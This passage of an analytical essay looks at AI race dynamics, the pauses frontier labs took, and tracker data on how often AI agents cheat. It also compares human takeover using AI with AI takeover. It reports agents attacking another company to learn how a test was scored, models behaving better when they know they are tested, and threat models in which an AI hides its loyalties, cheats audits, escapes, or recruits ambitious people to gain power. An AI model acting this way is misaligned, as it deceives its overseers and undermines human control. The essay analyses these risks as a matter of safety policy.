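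Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, safety and security researchers can use the model, but Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making the next generation more capable. This gives people some time to study the model before Anthropic uses it to help build a successor, which is the step where an undetected fault could spread.

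These delays set the companies back. At the pace of early 2026, a six-week standstill would lose Anthropic about 1.5 points on Epoch AI's index, less than half the spread among the top four American companies at the time. The actual loss is probably smaller because Anthropic is continuing small-scale research. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and in November it still had one of the two best models on the index. A leading company can apparently stop for a few weeks without losing its place, but nobody has tried stopping for six months.

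The pauses were also limited in other ways. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company, when continuing as before would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. Nolan reported that on 28 August, ten days after announcing its first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Astra had shown early signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI added restrictions on 7 August. By 8 September, Astra was publicly available. OpenAI may have finished the necessary safety work in that month, but a month is not long for a model in its highest category of danger.

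Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days, but his own company, Anthropic, is trying a waiting period of 14 days. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic has never done this before and is starting small. The rest looks like corner-cutting in the sense used here, because Anthropic would take a stronger precaution if its rivals had to take it too.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks it can be rational for a laboratory to stop alone. He argues that when the danger is high enough, one laboratory's decision to stop makes it easier for others to do the same. In 2026, Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses, which is consistent with his argument. But Anthropic had also had its own incidents, so it may have slowed down for the same reasons as OpenAI without being influenced by it.

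### How much is the developer's own choice?

Companies in the same race behave very differently. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios and includes these results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
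| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Companies facing the same rivals should not differ this much if competitive pressure alone determined how models behave. One of the two Google models cheats nearly eight times as often as the other, although Google built both under much the same pressure. The gap must come from differences in how Google built them, such as their size, their training or how much alignment work they received.

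The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly found that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model" and does not depend on capability alone, The Decoder reported. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's rate was much lower in Gray Swan's comparison, but the tasks were different, so the difference doesn't measure improvement. However, Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the last of those three models, and OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident. A company that decides to reduce cheating can probably do so while staying at the frontier.

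Competition could still influence those decisions. A company struggling to keep up may spend less on alignment, as the runner-up does in the 2013 race model. SpaceXAI, which had the least computing power of the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, fits this pattern, but Google does not. Five models are too few to test the idea.

Comparing competitors also can't show how the race affects all of them. Every rate in the table might be lower if developers had more time. Researchers would need to see how the same developer behaves with and without a close rival, and no frontier company has recently been without one.

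Gray Swan's figures also measure a narrow kind of conduct. Developers have a commercial reason to stop agents from cheating, because customers dislike it. They have less commercial reason to supervise unreleased models carefully, because customers can't see whether they do. Coxon said it is "just a daily fact" of working with models that they know when they are being tested, so some may behave better in a test than outside it. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that carried out a million similar tasks would cheat about 8,000 times.

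## Whether rule by a few would be worse than losing control to AI

Both dangers range from mild to terrible. The break-in at Hugging Face was a brief loss of control that killed nobody. A leader who used AI to rule unchecked for ten years and then lost power would do far more harm than that, but much less than an AI takeover that killed everyone. It is harder to compare the worst outcomes of each danger, which are a permanent dictatorship by a person or small group and an AI takeover.

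An AI takeover might not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects it to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die just as a side effect of rapid industrialisation. Both writers call the subject very speculative. Greenblatt doubts that the difference between a takeover that kills 25% of people and one that kills 90% should change most people's priorities much. The death toll matters more when comparing AI takeover with dictatorship, because the main argument for preferring a dictator is that some people would probably survive.

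### Davidson's argument

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues for the claim in its title. Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, calls the essay a rough research note.

He starts from the behaviour of current AI models, which he thinks are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Humans fall far short of their own moral standards, and he thinks this is partly because evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Selfishness also benefits people within their own lifetimes, since society punishes some of it but can't read their thoughts or watch them all the time.

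Developers have much more control over what an AI learns. A model first learns from a huge body of human writing, which includes plenty of cruelty and selfishness. Developers then reward it for answers that people judge to be helpful, harmless and honest. They can constantly monitor its behaviour and, to some extent, its reasoning, and they can reward good conduct far more often than any parent could. Davidson accepts that this gets harder once an AI is clever enough to trick the people rewarding it, but he hopes developers can use each generation of trustworthy AI to supervise the next.

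The claim about current models was more convincing in January 2025, when people mostly used them to answer questions. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company to find out how a test was scored, and Gray Swan found agents that cheated in more than half of their runs. Davidson had warned about something like this. He expected much more of future models' training to be on tasks such as programming, which a computer can score automatically. Such training could teach an AI to use resources efficiently and hate falling behind schedule, without teaching it to care about anyone. An AI with those drives might fill the future with activity that is worthless to people. He suggests training AIs that write code in simulated companies, where they would have to treat colleagues and customers well.

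Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, where readers challenged the comparison between models and people. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's Claude was more altruistic than the median Western adult in simulated games, and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But a model has nothing to lose in such a game, and people also talk more generously than they act. Testing how a model behaves when it could gain power is much harder.

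### The kind of ruler who takes over

Davidson's premises are about typical AI systems and typical people, but a typical person would not take over the world. The relevant comparison is between an AI that would seize power and a human who would. Alignment must have failed in at least one important way for an AI to do this, while a human who does it is probably unusually ruthless and may be narcissistic, manipulative and low in empathy, traits psychologists call the dark triad. *What is malevolence?* also predicts that people in positions of power, including those who control advanced AI, will be more malevolent than average.

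An invented example shows how this selection effect can reverse the ranking. Suppose a wonderful future scores 100 and a future with nothing of value scores 0. Of 100 people, 90 are decent and would bring about a future scoring 70 if they ruled, while 10 are ruthless and would bring about one scoring 20. Of 100 AI systems, 80 have good values and would bring about a future scoring 90, while 20 have strange values and would bring about one scoring 0. Half of the ruthless people and half of the strange AIs would seize power if they could. None of the decent people would, but a few of the AIs with good values might, because they think they could do more good that way.

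| Possible rulers | Average score of all 100 | Average score of those who would seize power |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 20 |
| AI systems, if 2 of the 80 with good values would seize power | 72 | 15 |
| AI systems, if 10 of the 80 with good values would seize power | 72 | 45 |

In this example, a random AI is a better ruler than a random person. But among those who would seize power, the AI is a worse ruler than the person if only two of the well-meaning systems would seize it, better if three would, and much better if ten would.

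Davidson thinks well-meaning AI systems might well seize power. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it accept correction and respect the law. If the training in values worked but the training in restraint failed, an AI that cared about human welfare might take over to promote it. He therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that an AI lacks restraint, but only moderate evidence that its values are bad. He still concludes that the selection effect, taken alone, is a reason to worry more about AI, because people know roughly how widely human values vary but have far less idea what a future AI might want.

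The commenter evhub replied that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. A takeover would be a sign that alignment was hard, so it would be a mistake to assume the AI's training had mostly worked. Another commenter pointed out that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where it barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds. An almost aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so Davidson's argument is more persuasive in those cases.

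The selection effect should also weaken as takeovers become easier. A plotter who needs years of lying and violence to win has to be ruthless, but an executive who could seize a country in an afternoon might be an opportunist with fairly ordinary morals. Similarly, an AI that could easily overpower everyone might do so after only a small lapse in restraint.

### What each ruler might want

An AI's values could be far stranger than any human's. Davidson doubts this. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and machines learn, and he expects an AI to pursue goals that people would recognise and broadly approve of. A critic on LessWrong objected that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. In one well-known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

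That example supports only half of Davidson's claim. People can easily understand the goal of finding rulers, so the system didn't learn anything alien, but nobody would want a civilisation devoted to it. An AI's goals can be understandable and still leave no room for people. The critic also expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, but admitted having no strong evidence for this.

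A dictator would probably want some people to live well. The same critic argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, and that most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as love, admiration or obedience, has to come from other people. A dictator might therefore look after a family, a circle of friends or even a whole nation, while an AI might have no use for anybody.

But past tyrants also kept people alive because they needed them. Another commenter suggested that Hitler protected his inner circle for practical reasons, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everyone with people or machines he preferred. A dictator might also find AI companions as satisfying as human ones. Nobody has ever had that much power, so we can't tell from history how such a person would behave. More hopefully, Davidson mentions that some ruthless people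 may hurt others mainly to get ahead, and would have less reason to do so once they had won.

Cruelty is the strongest reason to fear a human ruler more than an AI. People sometimes torture for pleasure or revenge, while an AI with strange goals would have no such motive unless its training accidentally created one. For anyone who thinks prolonged torture is worse than death, a small chance of a sadistic ruler can outweigh a large chance of a merely selfish one. Suppose one of the five people who would seize power in the invented example was a sadist whose rule would score −200. The average score for a human takeover would then fall from 20 to −24, far below the average for even the worse group of AIs.

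Davidson thinks competence also favours AI, since a system clever enough to take over should avoid disastrous mistakes. He considers this very important but admits that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. A human who takes over with AI would presumably have such advice, so AI has the advantage only if the ruler ignores it.

Even a fairly decent dictator might waste most of what the future could offer. *How to make the future better* argues that a dictator probably wouldn't have the best moral views and would have nobody else to trade with. When many groups share power, each can get much of what it cares about through bargaining, even if they never agree about ethics. Rule by a single AI would have the same drawback as dictatorship. If many AI systems with different goals held power, they could trade with one another, but this would help people only if some of those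 systems cared about them.

Davidson ends by leaning towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad. One commenter noted that the title says only that a human takeover "might" be worse, but that many readers were taking it to mean "worse in expectation", or worse on average across possible outcomes. After reading the arguments, the commenter still thought human rule would be better on average, but was very uncertain.

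Davidson's title is right, since a cruel dictator who never lost power could be worse than extinction. The stronger claim, that a human takeover would be worse on average than an AI takeover, is harder to defend after the agents' misbehaviour in 2026, which fits Davidson's own warning about training on automated tasks. Someone who gives great weight to extreme suffering could still reasonably fear a human takeover more.

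### Could anyone undo it?

Dictators have lost power because they fell ill, died or could no longer rely on the people around them. Advanced AI could weaken all three limits. AI soldiers and officials might never turn against a ruler, and better medicine could keep that ruler alive. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the course of the future.

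The same article describes how a dictator's regime could outlast its founder. Whoever is in charge writes a constitution, trains an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it, then gives that AI the power to do so. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Ordinary dynasties change because heirs want different things from their parents, but an AI could keep a precise record of the founder's aims and continue to follow them.

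This claim concerns only what would be technically possible. A dictator would also have to want a permanent regime, describe it well enough in a constitution and build an AI that followed that constitution correctly. If the AI obeyed the constitution above everything else, it might refuse to let even the dictator relax the rules later.

A human takeover is more likely to be temporary than an AI takeover, especially if it happens before AI can replace most soldiers and officials. An AI would have less to do to make its rule permanent, because it wouldn't age, could copy itself, and wouldn't have to choose an heir. A human ruler might be vulnerable for years after a coup while building the machines that make rebellion impossible. In that time, the ruler could die, a foreign rival could intervene, or someone could persuade the ruler to share power. But if the plotter already has AI far beyond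 human ability, the vulnerable period could be very short.

Extinction is the only outcome that is certain to be irreversible. In a debate on LessWrong, one side argued that this makes it far worse than even a genocidal dictatorship, because survivors might eventually build something better. The other side saw little moral difference between extinction and even a large population living under a ruler's absolute control. That reply is more convincing if the ruler can prevent any future rebellion. Otherwise, the chance of recovery is a strong reason to prefer the dictatorship.

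The future could also become fixed without an AI takeover. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century. More than half of that reduction would come from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity, such as a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, but it is a reason not to assume that humanity could recover from anything short of an AI takeover.

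### Handing over power willingly

People might also give AI power deliberately. In *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026, Scott Alexander separates two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans even at the expense of human interests, which he calls very bad. Supporters of "handover" want to put people's interests first, but think aligned AI in control might serve them better.

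Alexander's argument in *Against Against Handover* begins with the fear that a human dictator could take power, since whoever commands an army of machines could use it for a coup. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve each order, they could still stage a coup together. He would therefore align the machines to democracy, so that they would refuse orders to carry out a coup, as loyal soldiers do now. He considers this already a form of handover, because AI would have the final say over who governs. He then imagines voters electing an AI president wiser and more honest than any human candidate.

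The selection effect that makes an AI takeover look so bad would not apply to an AI that people chose to put in power, because its having power would not show whether it would have seized power by force. But people would have to know that its values were good before giving it control, and a misaligned AI has every reason to seem trustworthy until then. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks how anyone could be sure. She also objects that most of humanity has never agreed to such a plan, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards.

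The idea became a public dispute between AI companies in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Defenders of this view compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

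Rival executives had already begun to distance themselves from the idea. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and said the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, and that some welcomed it.

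Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

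Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. thezvi wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that it matched Amodei's other public statements, but that no company seemed to have a workable alternative to handover if it built superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks and was writing a week after Anthropic's record-setting stock-market debut. His rivals also stood to gain from making Anthropic look extreme.

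Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is compatible with his denial if he meant individual tasks. But tasks and government may be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Ball's own views, describes a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests money better than people can. The company's managers would have a strong incentive to stop interfering, because interference would only slow the AI down. If every company did the same, people could lose control of the economy without voting to hand it over.

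Amodei's case against rule by AI is the same as his case against autocracy. He doubts that autocrats make better decisions than democracies, but thinks people should refuse to give up self-determination even if they do. By that standard, a kind dictator and a kind AI are both illegitimate, however well they govern. Alexander treats the state more like a service and judges it by how well people would live, so someone who agrees with him could prefer a trustworthy AI to any human ruler.

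## How each danger raises or lowers the other

A human takeover and an AI takeover could each help bring about the other. Fear of domination can start the race in which developers cut corners, and someone who uses AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI. A few of these links already appear in government documents, but the rest are arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### The prize of dominance

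The more a developer or country stands to lose by coming second, the more risk it will take to come first. Enmity between competitors has this effect in the 2013 race model. In the comments under his LessWrong post on the coups report, Davidson argued that the possibility of a human takeover raises the stakes further, because the winner could gain personal dominance over everyone, including the losers.

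*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The argument assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, which would require overcoming other countries' nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumption makes the race more dangerous. Only a very sudden jump in ability could give such an advantage, because rivals would notice gradual progress and could catch up or attack. But a sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the AI. And whoever commanded an AI that could defeat China's army could also use it at home. For a win to be worth having, a country would need to avoid a war, keep control of the AI and preserve its own democracy. If we assume, purely for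 illustration, a 70% chance of achieving each, the chance of achieving all three is only about a third.

Katzke and Futerman don't try to prove that superintelligence would bring this advantage. If it wouldn't, there is less reason to race and less to fear from the winner. But believing in the advantage is enough to make leaders race for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The paper also finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could start a race by preparing to win one.

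The clearest official statement that speed matters more than safety comes from the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Its AI strategy, dated 9 January, calls military AI a race and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." The department wants to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so a fault that took two months to find could already be in military systems. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

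This is observed evidence that officials use the race to justify accepting more risk. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the strategy mostly covers how the military uses finished models. The strategy also does not define "imperfect alignment". Only a record of a test the board waived would show that anyone had cut a corner.

The same reasoning appears outside government. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk, and that the country couldn't risk slowing down to wait for proper legislation.

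### Closer ties between the state and the companies

The Department of War's strategy also shows how a race can help concentrate power. It uses competition to justify a wartime approach, though it does not declare a legal emergency. It directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to use models without company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services must include a clause allowing "any lawful use".

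Trump went further on 5 June 2026 with a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, it requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring its model's use for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On this account, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation punished Anthropic for restraining officials rather than excluding an unsafe supplier.

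The memorandum also bars companies from disabling or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This could prevent one kind of coup, since a chief executive could not lawfully paralyse an army by switching off its AI. But it would also stop a company from withdrawing its AI from a president who was misusing it.

Other parts of the memorandum could reduce both dangers. Agencies are to bring in several competing suppliers quickly, test AI before using it, and make sure they can shut it down. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, especially in keeping human commanders accountable, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that nobody has settled whether the company, the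 president's own lawyers, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable. He thinks Congress should.

The link between racing and secrecy is less well established. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to superintelligence would have to develop it quickly, secretly and without public input. The Department of War's strategy has a classified annex, but militaries keep secrets even when they aren't in a race. The NSA's reported request to confine cryptography research to a small team is also ambiguous evidence, because codes need protection whether or not anyone is racing.

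### Rulers who depend on AI they can't check

Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with a lot of power. Human supervisors might notice if the AI was pursuing aims of its own, but the plotter couldn't easily use them because most people would oppose the coup. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report, made this point in the discussion under Davidson's post.

Davidson listed things a plotter might do that would greatly increase the risk of an AI takeover. The plotter might train advanced AI to hide its loyalties and cheat on audits, or get a single company's AI into the armed forces. The plotter might also follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having them independently checked. A misaligned system could use the same access and skill at deception for its own ends.

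A misaligned AI might also seek out ambitious people and offer them power. Davidson calls this strategy "divide and rule" and compares it to how he believes the Spanish conquistadors gained influence in the Americas. An AI too weak to defeat a government might still help a general win a power struggle in return for control of some military systems, and the general could think he was in charge long after the AI had stopped needing him.

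Both links are arguments, and the first is stronger. It follows from what a coup requires, since a plotter who avoids human help has to rely on AI. The second assumes an AI that already plans to gain power and can judge whom to approach, and Davidson supports it with a historical analogy.

### Does preventing coups make AI takeover more likely?

Davidson wrote that so few people work on preventing coups that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter on his post objected that a human takeover might end the race, and with it most of the risk of an AI takeover. In that case, preventing the coup could make things worse.

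Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy 10% of it. A coup that removed any chance of an AI takeover would destroy 10% of that value, while the expected loss without the coup would equal the chance of an AI takeover. The coup would therefore be the lesser evil if that chance was above 10%, and the commenter thought most people who had considered AI risk carefully would put it higher.

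Finnveden agreed that the risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. The coup would end the race within one country. It would also suggest that alignment was going well, because an AI able to take over a country would have given the power to the person who asked for it. But he thought this evidence undermined the objection. If alignment was going that well, an AI takeover had probably been unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced a future with no takeover. For example, if the chance of an AI takeover would have been only 5% without the coup, the coup would raise the average loss from 5% to 10%.

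Another participant doubted that a coup would make the world so much safer. Other countries could still be racing, and a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place only while that was useful. A successful coup would also suggest that society had neglected basic precautions, including some against AI takeover. If the AI still had a 20% chance of taking over later, the average loss after the coup would be 28%. The coup would then be the lesser evil only if an AI takeover had been more than 28% likely without it.

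Finnveden accepted part of this reply. He added that if the AI was certain to end up in control, people might call such a leader's coup either a human takeover or an AI takeover, but the danger would be the same. He also thought that a country with a big lead in AI could probably end the international race after a coup, though not if the race was very close.

Davidson agreed that his original claim assumed work against coups doesn't change the risk of an AI takeover, and that people should check this assumption. He thought most such work would reduce both risks. Finnveden expected the effect to vary a lot between measures. If a government required audits for hidden loyalties because it feared a coup, those audits might also find misalignment. But other precautions against coups could make an AI takeover more likely.

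A successful coup could in theory prevent something worse, as the objection holds, but that is a poor reason to oppose precautions against coups. Those precautions also stop failed attempts, in which a plotter gives AI dangerous powers and never gains control. Davidson's answer is more convincing for measures that expose hidden activity than for measures that change the number of developers. He guessed, for example, that merging frontier projects would make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely.

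### Leads and close rivals

Close rivals check one another's power but leave each other less time for safety work. A company far ahead has more time for that work but also a better chance of dominating everyone else.

A company that uses up its lead on safety can no longer use it to dominate. If it is six months ahead and stops for six months, its rival catches up. But nobody can make the company use its lead this way, and automated research could give it both time for caution and the means to dominate. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its AI speeds up all research twelvefold, including safety research. It could stop improving its models for one month, do a year's worth of safety work in that time, and still be two years' worth of ordinary progress ahead when its rival automated research.

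The effect of close rivals can be observed today, but no frontier company has recently had a multi-year lead, so how a company would use one is a guess.

### Alignment as an instrument of power

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment tends to make an AI takeover less likely while making AI more useful to anyone who wants to dominate others, since an AI that ignores its owner can't carry out the owner's plans. They call this a trade-off whose size depends on whom the AI serves and how well it is aligned.

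An AI aligned only with a company's chief executive has no reason to consider anyone else's interests, while one aligned with everybody would have to refuse if the chief executive ordered a coup. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent an AI takeover without giving any person complete control. But it could also combine both dangers by producing an AI that is obedient enough to help with one catastrophic crime and still unsafe when left alone.

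Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish an AI that shares its owner's current goals from one that follows its owner's goals as they change. The second kind is more useful to a dictator, whose plans have many steps and need frequent revision. Training an AI to accept correction is a common safety aim, but a system that accepts any correction from one person will keep obeying that person even as their aims get worse.

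Some of the evidence for this link comes from existing techniques. In one common method of alignment training, one model judges another's answers against written principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced this method, acknowledges that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A little further training can also remove a model's safeguards, so anyone who can retrain a model can change whom it serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's larger claim, that better alignment would lead to catastrophic misuse of far more capable AI, still rests on argument rather than observation.

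Stopping alignment research would be a bad response, because it would leave the risk of an AI takeover in place. Some safety work is also of little use to a dictator, and evidence that a model schemes against its developers might even discourage someone from using it in a coup. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested that AI systems should follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, to maintain a balance of power. Such an AI would not act as a chief executive's private army, but it could still do a great deal of useful work for the company.

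### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without a coup or an unsafe AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour to function. Businesses care what people want because people have wages to spend. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output.

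If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals to automate their armies and administrations. As governments and companies come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them, even if each step toward automation is sensible and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

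They compare the result to states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil revenue rather than taxes. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy, might make the political problem worse, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder version of this future, people remain rich but decide very little. In the worst, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

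This combines parts of both dangers. Competition drives it, as in a race, and a company that drops human oversight to keep up with a rival may well be cutting corners. Most people lose power, as they would under a dictator, but no person or group necessarily gains it.

Kulveit and colleagues point to incentives that already exist, including companies' lobbying against AI regulation and states' competition over AI research, but their prediction that people will permanently lose influence still rests on argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that giving decisions to aligned AI could be very good for people, because they are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why society couldn't deal with problems as they appear.

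Kulveit and colleagues argue that the problems reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence the politicians and public who might have stopped it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the owners also eventually lose control. If they continue to understand and control what their AI does, the more likely result is an ordinary concentration of power in the owners' hands.

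### Measures that should reduce both

A would-be dictator and a misaligned AI both need powerful AI that others aren't watching closely, and a way to turn its abilities into control over institutions. Four measures make these harder to get.

| Measure | Effect on a would-be dictator | Effect on a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny of models used inside companies | Makes it harder to keep the best AI secret or give it a hidden loyalty | Gives outsiders a chance to find hidden aims before the model helps build its successor |
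| Protection for staff who report wrongdoing | Makes it riskier to give improper orders | Helps warnings get past managers who want to continue |
| Security against theft and tampering | Stops outsiders from taking a model and insiders from secretly changing it | Makes it harder for a model to escape or alter its successors |
| Limits on who may instruct a model | Stops one person from commanding everything | Leaves less to gain from winning over one powerful person |

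Outside scrutiny works only if the inspectors don't answer to the person they might have to stop. One reader of Davidson's post warned that leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies to supervise AI companies, or race harder against China. Outside inspectors, such as the evaluators some developers now allow to work inside their companies, would do more good if they could also report to a legislature or court. Davidson acknowledged that someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might see transparency as an obstacle, but he thought no company or project deserved that much trust.

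Staff can often see a problem before outsiders do. Protecting them from dismissal would help where they understand a danger and managers want them to keep quiet, but it wouldn't have fixed the communication failure at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. This protection will also become less useful as AI replaces the staff who could speak up.

Better security makes models harder to steal. This helps because a thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, and a rival can use one to catch up, which tightens the race. But security also protects the leader's advantage, and Katzke and Futerman warn that if rival countries can't steal superintelligence, they may attack the data centres instead. Companies should therefore protect their models while being open enough about the models' abilities and safeguards to reassure others.

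Limits on who may instruct a model have to cover the people at the top. A rule that soldiers need their commander's approval does little good if the commander is planning a coup. A contract that allows any lawful use also leaves a dangerous gap if the officials using the model decide what is lawful. Congress could close part of that gap by writing the most important prohibitions into law and requiring several independent people to approve high-risk orders. Developers could then train models to refuse orders that break those rules and to report attempts to get around them. People would need to test this training while they can still understand and overrule the AI, since a misaligned system might refuse orders to serve its own goals.

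## One frontier project or several

People's views on whether the West should build its most advanced AI in one project or several show most clearly which danger they fear more. A single project would end the race within the West but also remove the competitors that could keep it in check.

Only the US government could force a merger, because the leading Western developers are American and competition law normally works against monopolies. According to SoylentNews, Altman said in 2026 that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warning other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" frontier companies.

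Public ownership does not have to mean a merger. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared unrestrained corporate AI, but market incentives turned their companies into corporate giants. A government could buy both and let them keep competing, which would reduce investor pressure without leaving only one developer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly warns that the word "nationalization" can hide important differences.

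### What a merger would change

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how having a single project would affect racing, security and power. The government could create one by combining all the Western projects or by shutting down all but the leader.

Merging the West's frontier projects into one would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation might restrain separate companies almost as well. A merger would also end any competition among companies to be safer, including their incentive to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

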